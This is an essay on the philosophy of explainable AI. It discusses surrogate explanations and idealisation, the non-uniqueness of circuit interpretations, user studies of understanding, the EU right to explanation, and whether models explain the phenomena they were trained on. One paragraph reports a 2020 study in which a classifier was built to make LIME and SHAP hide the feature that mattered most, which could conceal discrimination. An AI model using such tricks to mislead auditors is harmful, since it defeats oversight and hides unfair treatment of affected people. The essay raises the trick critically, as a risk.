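Physicists can check the ideal gas model by putting back what it leaves out. Sullivan describes how they can derive a longer equation for real gases and add ever more detailed terms, which contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature. Writing out the surrogate's error is the same kind of check for the loan model, but nobody can do this for a model whose formula is too long to read. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard philosophical account of this kind of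 check is itself too idealised, and that scientists may have other ways to justify what they infer from a model. An obvious way for a lender is to run the model on more applicants, including some who differ from the original applicant in two respects at once.

Some philosophers think that idealisations help people understand precisely because they are false. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, disagree, arguing that the falsehoods as such are valuable only in other ways, for example as a convenience. The loan surrogate supports their view. The applicant learns from the surrogate because it is right about single changes, not because it is wrong about first-year employees. Those errors come from keeping the formula simple enough to read.

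### How an idealisation can deceive

Sullivan thinks Fleisher showed only that methods like LIME aim at harmless idealisation, and not that they achieve it. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute. To reduce the computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to drop the assumption. To separate good idealisations from deceptive ones, Sullivan proposes examining four things about an explanation method:

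- its purpose, such as helping people understand a decision or telling them how to change it
- the practice of idealisation it follows, and what justifies that practice
- the norms of that practice, and whether the method passes a test based on them
- the explanation that users receive, and whether it suits the purpose and makes its limits clear

An idealisation is successful only if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. For the tests, Sullivan suggests three rules based on Strevens's account. Write b for the opaque model, e for the explanation model and X for all the features of a case:

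> Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
> Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for any set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant.
> Prob: one of the other rules holds with probability above a threshold t.

The loan surrogate fails the map rule because of applicants like the one on £40,000, but it passes the elimination rule too easily. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's favourite colour, which the model ignores. The surrogate gives colour a weight of zero, and removing colour changes no decisions. But the elimination rule only tests whether an explanation picks out the right features, and the surrogate's problem is how it combines them. This example supports Sullivan's suspicion that a method may have to satisfy both rules.

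The prob rule is easier to satisfy. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method approached 85 per cent agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. The loan surrogate does better. It agrees with the model about 23, or 92 per cent, of the 25 possible applicants who earn between £10,000 and £50,000, in steps of £10,000, and have spent one to five whole years in their jobs. But the two exceptions are both well-paid people in their first year, whom the surrogate wrongly approves. A high rate of agreement can hide an error that always affects the same group, much as the Dutch model's error always counted against farms.

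Counterfactual explanations may seem immune to these problems, because they come directly from the model's own outputs. Sullivan argues that they involve idealisation too, since someone has to select a few changes from many, and a good selection for one purpose may be a bad one for another. Sandra Wachter and colleagues (2018) wanted counterfactuals to explain decisions, to help people contest them and to show people what to change. Suppose the applicant hears that she needs to earn £26,700 and finds that she can do so only by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job fall to zero, and so does her score. The counterfactual was true of the model, which treats income and years as independent, but it was bad advice because they are not independent in her life. (Whether a model's patterns hold in the world it was trained on is a separate question.)

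Good advice may also be a bad explanation. If a model refused people loans mainly because of their sex, advice on what to change would have to omit sex and so hide the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan would allow the omission only if the lender made clear that it was giving advice and not its reasons. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice.

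Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all risk distorting things that do make a difference. One remedy she suggests is using several of them together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Comparing two surrogates shows how this could help. For the person who earns £40,000 and has one year in the job, the local formula is x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, so an extra £10,000 adds only 1 point to her score. Neither surrogate represents how the value of income depends on time in the job, but anyone who compares them can see it. Sullivan warns that researchers have yet to develop a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and that several at once may confuse people. This remedy may therefore suit engineers better than applicants.

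### Whether these outputs are scientific explanations

Adrian Erasmus and colleagues argued in 2021 that theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to natural phenomena. They accept a deduction of a network's output from its parameters and input as an explanation in Hempel's sense, however long the deduction is, because they hold that a complex explanation is still an explanation.

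Páez replies that the claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produces the output, known or unknown, which is roughly how Craver uses the word. Páez thinks the claim is false if it means that people can always give a true account of where the output came from. His three arguments that it is false vary in strength.

He argues that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using, because many different settings would have fitted the training data about equally well. This seems to be a mistake, because once training is over, the bank's engineers can open a file and read the parameters, even if the training data don't determine them.

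He also argues that no one can make sense of how the inputs lead to the output, because they pass through so many intertwined transformations. That is often true, and when it is, the deduction gives nobody any understanding. But this stops the deduction from being an explanation only if explanations must be able to produce understanding, which Potochnik holds and Craver denies.

Páez's best argument relies on Hempel's view that a finite list of statements about particular cases is not a law. Páez says that a description of a trained model is such a list. However, the function that the parameters define is not limited to a finite number of cases. The formula x₁x₂ gives a score to every possible applicant. Páez himself says that a model's infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs make it more like a law than a single fact. But the model does lack another kind of generality, because Boyle's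 law applies to many gases, whereas the formula applies to one bank's model, which the bank may retrain.

Páez concludes that we should stop talking about explainable AI and aim for "understandable AI". He judges whether someone understands a system by her success in using it, and thinks that a surrogate need only be true enough of the model. Researchers can therefore study understanding in experiments with users, but his account does not settle the dispute about surrogates, because whether a surrogate is true enough depends on how the model is used. The loan model's surrogate is true enough for working out what another year would add, but not for predicting who will get a loan among people in their first year. Strevens's test gave the same verdicts, also because the surrogate is right about some things and wrong about others.

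The change of name is also a problem for anyone who thinks that understanding why something is so requires a correct explanation. Suppose the applicant learns that she scored 6 and needed 8, and that one more year would have added the missing 2 points. If none of this counts as an explanation, then on their view she doesn't understand why the bank refused her. It seems more natural to say that she understands why to some degree, and that she has a correct explanation of this refusal but not of the whole model.

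### Circuits inside the network

Surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactuals depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, but different calculations can produce the same outputs. A network might compute x₁x₂ by adding logarithms, for example, or by subtracting squares:

> x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4

For the applicant at (2, 3), this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. All three methods would give her the same explanation whichever calculation the network used.

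Researchers who want to know which calculation it is have to look inside. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. A circuit is a part of the network that connects some of its inputs to some of its outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe two strategies for explaining a network in this way:

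- **Circuit first.** Researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network, and then work out what its parts do. In a circuit that recognises rectangles, some parts might detect edges and others right angles, and a final part might check that there are four right angles.
- **Algorithm first.** Researchers guess an algorithm and look for places in the network that correspond to its steps. They then change the activations in those places and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

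Networks can be described in terms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions work from the 1990s on networks that read a sentence piece by piece. That work described the networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this research can produce genuine scientific explanations. A network that performs well on new cases has learned some structure from its training data. They regard this internal structure as an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the activations in each layer. Suppose the loan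 network uses squares, so its intermediate values are 25 and 1 when it scores the applicant. An explanation that uses logarithms would give the same score but predict intermediate values of about 0.69 and 1.10, so it would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must concern the network itself, not the product a company has built around it, describe things that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be open to refutation. A LIME surrogate does not meet these conditions, since nothing in the loan model adds 3x₁ to 2x₂.

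Their view partly escapes Páez's objection. It is trivial that a network contains whatever produces its outputs, but not that people can find a description of it short enough to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this second claim is a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and that the project would be intractable without it.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also claim that the underlying explanation of a network's behaviour is unique. Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's criteria would single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to test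 every circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 acceptable interpretations each. When they started with two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and a part of the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations were incompatible, which Méloux and colleagues define as having the same goal and simplifying in the same way, but attributing different algorithms to the network or locating the same algorithm in different places. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are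 very different from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

Some of the surplus explanations probably come from redundancy. The circuit test shows which parts of the network would be enough to compute XOR on their own, not which parts compute it when the whole network is running. Similarly, Baker's agreement to lose the boxing match was enough to ensure that Able would win, although it was an uppercut that knocked Baker out. A stricter test might distinguish the causes from the backups, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to give a causal justification for whatever they leave out.

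Other surplus explanations come from describing numbers as "on" or "off". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count anything above 0.2 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we count only values above 0.5, it computes "and". Checking what the next layer does with the number doesn't always settle which interpretation is right. Méloux and colleagues required each interpretation to be consistent from one layer to the next, and many still passed. It isn't clear that there is any further fact about which operation the neuron performs.

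Explanatory faithfulness would exclude some of these interpretations, because calling an activation "on" doesn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.9. But if an explanation has to match every activation exactly, only the network itself qualifies, and Rudin's argument applies again. If an approximate match is enough, several explanations may fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on their purpose. They can still call the underlying explanation unique if they mean the mechanism itself, as Craver would, and allow that people can describe it in more than one way.

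Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the ones they have predict the network's behaviour and help control it. This is reasonable for explanations that pass the intervention test, since each correctly predicts what happens when an engineer changes the activations it identifies. It is less reasonable for the 85 circuits, because an engineer who disables one to stop the network from computing XOR may find that another still computes it.

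### How models differ from gases and planets

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because it applies the methods of natural science to mathematical objects. Researchers form conjectures about features they can't see directly, as physicists did with subatomic particles, and test them by experiment. Their instruments also depend on theory. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a network's activations down into features that people may be able to recognise. Researchers who use one assume that only a few features are active at a time and that they add together in a simple way. The surplus of explanations also has a parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points.

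The comparison fails in other ways, some of which make models easier to study. An engineer can read every parameter and activation exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly. Physicists have never known a gas so completely, and they use idealisations partly because they don't know or can't measure everything. The engineer already has a full and accurate account of how the model produced a score, and needs a simpler one only because she can't follow it.

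Models are harder to explain in other respects. Sullivan points out that idealisations in natural science often move from particular cases towards general patterns. LIME does the opposite, distorting a model's general behaviour to focus on one decision. A surrogate that is good for one applicant may be useless for the next, so somebody has to check it each time. Physicists also generally know where the ideal gas law is inaccurate, but most loan applicants don't know that a surrogate is an approximation.

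Finally, unlike a gas, a machine-learning model can be designed to mislead the people studying it. Sullivan reports that in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues got LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the feature that mattered most to a classifier. A lender could use the same trick to conceal discrimination, and an applicant who saw only the explanation could not tell.

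## Whether people given such explanations understand the model

A loan applicant may learn nothing from an honest and accurate explanation because she can't follow it or doesn't know what to do with it. Páez proposed judging people's understanding of a model by how well they use it, and researchers have run many experiments on what explanations help people do. The results look inconsistent, partly because researchers counted very different things as understanding.

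### Knowing how a model works and being able to use it

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of understanding people can gain from an explanation. Comprehension is "knowing that", which for a model means knowing how it works. Enabledness is "knowing how", or being able to do something with the model. Both can be shallow or deep.

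The loan model that multiplies income by years in the job illustrates all four combinations. An applicant with shallow comprehension knows that the bank considers both features. One with deep comprehension also knows that the bank multiplies them, so a pay rise helps an applicant more the longer she has been in her job. With shallow enabledness, she can follow the advice to wait another year. If her enabledness is deep, she can also work out for herself that moving to a better-paid job would ruin her chances.

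A person can have either comprehension or enabledness without the other. Most native English speakers know when to say "I am reading" and when to say "I read", but many couldn't state the rule. A foreign student may know the rule and still get it wrong in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think that such cases are limited, because deep enabledness usually requires some comprehension, and practice tends to deepen comprehension. They suggest giving people a task and then asking how they did it, because we can observe comprehension only through what people do, including what they say. Someone who succeeds but can't say how probably has shallower comprehension.

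### What the studies measure

Most studies use one or more of these measures:

- **Predicting the model.** Participants see new cases and say what the model will do, which researchers call forward simulation. An applicant who relied on the local surrogate would fail this test on well-paid people in their first year.
- **Spotting errors.** Participants try to notice when the model has gone wrong. In a variant used in *Conversational Explanations* (2025), they look at explanations of three models and pick the most accurate model.
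- **Deciding better.** Participants make decisions of their own, such as which borrowers will repay, and researchers check whether an explanation improves them.
- **Rating one's own understanding.** Participants say how well they think they understand.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, recommended testing understanding with prediction tasks followed by interviews, and with tasks in which people look for bugs. Experiments soon showed that different measures could give conflicting results. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in 2020 that people's ratings of explanations did not indicate how much the explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its behaviour better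 but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

Better decisions are the weakest evidence that people understand a model. A loan officer who always follows an accurate model's advice will make decisions that are just as accurate, even if she has no idea how the model works.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments in which people classified cases and were scored as right or wrong. People who received a model's advice with an explanation did better than people who received no help, by an average of 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). But most of this benefit seems to come from the advice. In comparisons with people who received advice alone, covering about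 7,700 participants, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54 per cent of those with only the advice.

Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies that Haag judged least likely to be biased, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. The type of explanation made no significant difference. However, to make the results easier to compare, Haag left out studies in which participants predicted what the model would do. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that explanations improve decisions only slightly on average, but it does not show whether people understood the models.

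The average also hides differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to assess how much the explanations could have added to what people already knew. In one experiment, participants tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably helped. In the other, they judged the sentiment of a text, and explanations made little difference, which is unsurprising because they contained little information about the right answer that people lacked. But even an explanation that helps someone detect a deceptive text could leave them no better informed about how the model works.

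In a study of house prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) assigned 236 people to four groups. One group received no explanations, one saw how important each feature was, one received ordinary counterfactuals, and one received interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. For the loan applicant, an interval counterfactual might be that she would have got the loan on any income between £26,700 and £40,000.

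The participants completed three sets of trials. In the first, they saw a description of a house, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. In the second, they saw only the description, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate. In the third, they chose whether to make an estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. The interval group left it to the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but not when some features of the house were hidden.

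Röber and colleagues count the smaller errors in the first set as better understanding of the model, and conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior. Both claims go beyond the results. The interval group did better than the group without explanations, but not significantly better than the other two groups. Participants in the first set could also see the AI's prediction, which tended to be more accurate than their own estimates, so they could have improved simply by moving their estimates closer to it. The interval group was also readier to rely on the AI, which makes this more likely. The second set is a better test of whether people had learned how the model behaves, and the explanations made no detectable difference there. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that little understanding carried over.

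*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that in user studies, explanations given as rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

### Whether people can predict the model

If an explanation fails to help people predict a model's behavior, the explanation may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate but people may be unable to use it. Earlier studies had trouble separating these possibilities. Some compared methods that differed in appearance and complexity as well as accuracy, and many used pictures, which people can often classify without any explanation.

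Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided both problems in an experiment with 200 participants. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They simulated an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes by the shape of one stretch of each line. A coloured band showed participants which stretch the AI had supposedly used. The band overlapped with the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without this feedback.

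Participants predicted the AI less accurately when the overlap was 70 or 55 per cent than when it was complete. Accuracy was no lower at 55 per cent than at 70, and the result for 85 per cent was inconclusive. The less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

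This seems to be direct evidence that having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. Everyone in the top group saw equally accurate explanations, and many still could not use them, much as Newman's daughter could not apply the account of the wing to a hang-glider. However, the band showed only *where* the AI had looked, so participants had to infer from the examples what shape it was looking for. Strevens could reply that those who failed never had the full explanation. An accurate heatmap was not enough for many participants, but they might have succeeded if someone had told them the rule.

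Some participants had the opposite problem. They predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. Lipton might compare them to the orrery viewer, who understands the motion of Mars without being able to put it into words, although these participants did give an explanation, and it was wrong. Perhaps they responded to the right shape without realising it. Or they may have noticed some other feature that usually went with it, in which case their predictions would fail on lines that had only one of the two. Testing them on such lines would show which had happened, and would be a better test of understanding than more lines of the same kind as before.

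### Whether people know how well they understand

Michael Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people who had seen explanations of a model's individual decisions rated their understanding of the model lower after being tested on it than before. This is the same illusion of explanatory depth that earlier studies found when they asked people about zips and toilets. Later studies have looked more closely at when people's ratings can be trusted.

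In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy in predicting the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. When the explanations were less accurate, participants who felt they understood were not reliably better at predicting the AI. If this holds more widely, it is a serious problem, because users generally can't check whether an explanation is correct and so can't tell whether to trust their own sense of understanding.

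Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with empty ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long the person will live, among other things. A third of the participants practised without explanations. Another third read useful ones, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger payments. The rest read empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefit in the long run, which merely repeats that 70 is the best age. All three groups then took a test without help. Their average errors, in years, were:

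| Explanations during practice | Error in practice | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the group with empty ones. It also earned significantly more in accuracy bonuses than the group with no explanations, but the difference in error between those two groups was not significant. The group with empty explanations did no better than the group with none.

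Nevertheless, the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on what users say about explanations without also testing them. The conclusion is sensible, but being satisfied with an agent is not the same as feeling that one understands. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios and solve later ones. Those who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), but the ratings did not differ significantly between the useful and the empty explanations.

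So participants had some idea of how well they were doing, but they credited empty explanations for their performance nearly as much as useful ones. After each answer, the screen showed them how far off they had been, an advantage that a loan applicant lacks. The study also used an ordinary pension calculator and explanations that the researchers wrote themselves, so it shows how people respond to explanations in general rather than to the output of methods such as LIME.

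Researchers who collect only ratings can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI's decisions better, and trusted it more, when a language model added a written explanation to charts of how the AI worked. The feeling of understanding helped account for the increase in trust. That increase is justified if the text taught people something true about the AI, but not if the text was merely fluent, and the ratings would look the same in either case.

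Low ratings are just as hard to interpret. In a loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactuals rated their understanding of the explanations lower than did people who saw which features had mattered. They also rated their understanding of the information from the AI lower than did people who received its advice without an explanation. Perhaps the counterfactuals confused them, or perhaps they were judging their understanding more accurately, like the people who lowered their ratings after trying to explain how a zip works.

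### What people read into an explanation

People may also understand everything an explanation tells them and still misunderstand the model, because they draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this by training a small neural network on credit data and interviewing nine people about its decisions. The participants saw three explanations of a decision about raising someone's credit limit. One used SHAP values, another was a counterfactual, and the third was a set of curves showing how the score for that person would change if one feature rose or fell and the others stayed the same.

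The participants generally read the curves correctly when the curves contained the answer to a question. When they didn't, the participants often made up an answer without noticing. For example, they treated the curves as evidence of how important each feature was. The loan applicant would make the same mistake if she concluded that income contributed more to her score than the other feature because its curve was steeper. The two features can still have equal Shapley values. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can also go wrong, because learning that a feature lowered her score doesn't tell her whether a higher or a lower value would raise it.

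Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know details that the explanations hide in order to interpret them correctly. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes, perhaps because they didn't realise they had made any. For example, someone who thinks she has already read each feature's importance off the curves has no reason to look for it elsewhere.

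Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question and why, and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, although the improvement was in people's grasp of what the explanation left out. It is useful to know that the curves don't show importance, but a person can know this without knowing how the network reaches its decisions.

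In the studies with positive results, explanations helped most when they supplied information that people lacked and the test required it. Participants who had read that people with long lives should claim later could apply this to the next pensioner. But seeing why one house was expensive did not enable participants to predict the AI's price for another, which would have required a more general idea of how the model works. Correct explanations of single decisions can therefore give people some understanding of those decisions, at least if they know how to read the explanations, but there is little evidence that such explanations are enough for understanding the model as a whole.

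### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation they can understand. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked for an explanation under the EU's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

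The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

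For legal purposes, the court's view of explanation is closer to Potochnik's than to Craver's. A complete deduction of the applicant's score from the model's parameters would not give her the explanation she is entitled to. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people seriously affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

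Both rules concern the information that a company provides, and neither requires it to check that the recipient has understood. The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, and in the house-price study people who had seen counterfactuals were no better at predicting the AI than people given no explanation. This may not matter much for the law's purpose, because the data protection regulation gives people this information largely so that they can contest a decision. To do that, an applicant needs to notice if the bank used the wrong income or relied on something it should have ignored, which doesn't require predicting what it will tell other people. Of the usual measures of understanding, spotting errors comes closest to this. A bank could test its letters by putting a false income into some sample applications and seeing whether readers who know the true figure catch the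 mistake.

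## Whether explaining a model explains the world it was trained on

A loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model because it determines whether she gets the money. Medical researchers who train a model on patients' records usually care about the disease and use the model only to study it. They hope that an explanation of how the model predicts diabetes will tell them something about why people develop it. A model that predicts well has picked up some pattern in the records, but the pattern may have more to do with how hospitals treat patients than with how diabetes begins.

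### Sullivan on the link between model and phenomenon

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to using a model to understand a phenomenon, such as a disease, is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She considers this a greater obstacle than the model's opacity, the fact that nobody understands the model itself.

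Sullivan begins with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other type. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation because it shows how a city could become segregated even if its residents had only mild preferences about their neighbours. A how-actually explanation would show that this is what happened in real cities, which requires evidence from outside the model that people really move house for such reasons. Sullivan says that researchers found some limited evidence of this only many years later.

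She thinks the same is true of neural networks. Researchers at Mount Sinai built one called Deep Patient from the records of about 700,000 people. It predicts which of 78 conditions a patient will develop, including schizophrenia, more accurately than rival models. Yet it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. If they were right, the network predicts other diseases partly from doctors' decisions to order tests. Doctors often order a test because they already suspect something, so those decisions help predict a disease but don't show what causes it.

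Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two other networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so she thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The other uses photographs from dating sites to guess whether someone is gay. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network relied on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why people can learn much more from some of these networks than from others.

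Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misdescribed the uncertainty and overstated how much such models explain. Jensen argues that machine-learning models are already grounded in data, but researchers don't know which causal mechanisms underlie the dependencies a model has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. This seems a better description of Deep Patient, because the connection between tests and later illness is real but the reason for it is unknown. Deep Patient's predictions come with no proposed cause of illness, whereas Schelling's board at least models a possible cause of segregation.

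### Whether researchers must also understand the model

Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter. All three networks were opaque, and nobody knows how much more doctors would have learned from a transparent one.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, set out the opposing view, which they also find in de Regt. On this view, an opaque model may tell us whether a tumour is cancerous, but its answer doesn't improve our scientific understanding of tumours if we don't understand the model. They have since defended this position against Sullivan, at least for understanding why something happens.

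The dispute depends partly on a comparison with calculating factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Sullivan points out that a climate scientist whose program calculates them doesn't need to know which of several methods it uses. But the scientist knows what a factorial is, so she knows what the hidden steps achieve. Nobody knows what Deep Patient's hidden steps achieve, except that its predictions are often right. Sullivan accepts that people could learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks developers know more, because they know how they trained the network and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map can reveal an error like the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. But each map covers only one image, so a hundred reassuring maps don't guarantee that the next will be.

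Another reason to side with Beisbart and Räz is that computer scientists do not fully understand why networks do well on new cases. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, leaving no pattern to learn, and found that networks could still fit the images by memorising them. Networks trained on the correct labels do much better on new images than memorisation would allow, but theorists have only partly explained why. Until they have a fuller explanation, researchers can be less sure that a successful network isn't relying on an accident of its data.

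Sullivan could reply that this is just more link uncertainty. But then reducing it involves finding out which features the network relies on, which is a way of understanding the network. The developers of Deep Patient were doing this when they guessed about diabetes tests. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the model researchers need to understand. A doctor who knows that a network relies on the colour and border of a mole, and knows from other research why these matter, doesn't also need to know the network's parameters. How much researchers need to understand may also depend on the stakes. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that they need a more transparent model when a wrong conclusion would do more harm.

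### Oh and Jin's chain

Suppose researchers have a model that predicts accurately and an explanation that describes the model accurately. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this still doesn't entitle them to say how the phenomenon works. They represent the situation with three symbols:

- f is the phenomenon, treated as a function from circumstances to outcomes. (In the loan example, f stood for the model.)
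- h* is the trained model, which approximates f.
- g* is the explanation, which approximates h*.

A method E, such as SHAP, produces the explanation from the model, so g* = E(h*). The whole chain is:

> f ← h* ← g*

Each arrow points to the thing being approximated. Researchers test the two links separately. They check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what actually happens, and if it passes, they have some reason to believe its next prediction. They check the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model, and if it passes, they know something about what the model computes.

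But scientists usually want to know whether a feature in g* belongs to the structure of f, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. The reliability test uses only the phenomenon's outcomes and the faithfulness test uses only the model, so neither takes this structure as an input. Oh and Jin conclude that no combination of the results can establish a claim about structure, and that stricter versions of the tests would not help. For example, an account of a network's circuits contains more detail than a list of SHAP values, but the extra detail is about the network.

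### X-ray markers, posture and a water tank

Oh and Jin support this argument with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon more widely than in the last. In the first, from a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, networks learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays and did well on X-rays they had not seen. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were useful because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. At new hospitals, where this was not the case, the networks lost about half their performance.

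The saliency maps were faithful to the model throughout. They highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung. Researchers could tell which were signs of disease only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

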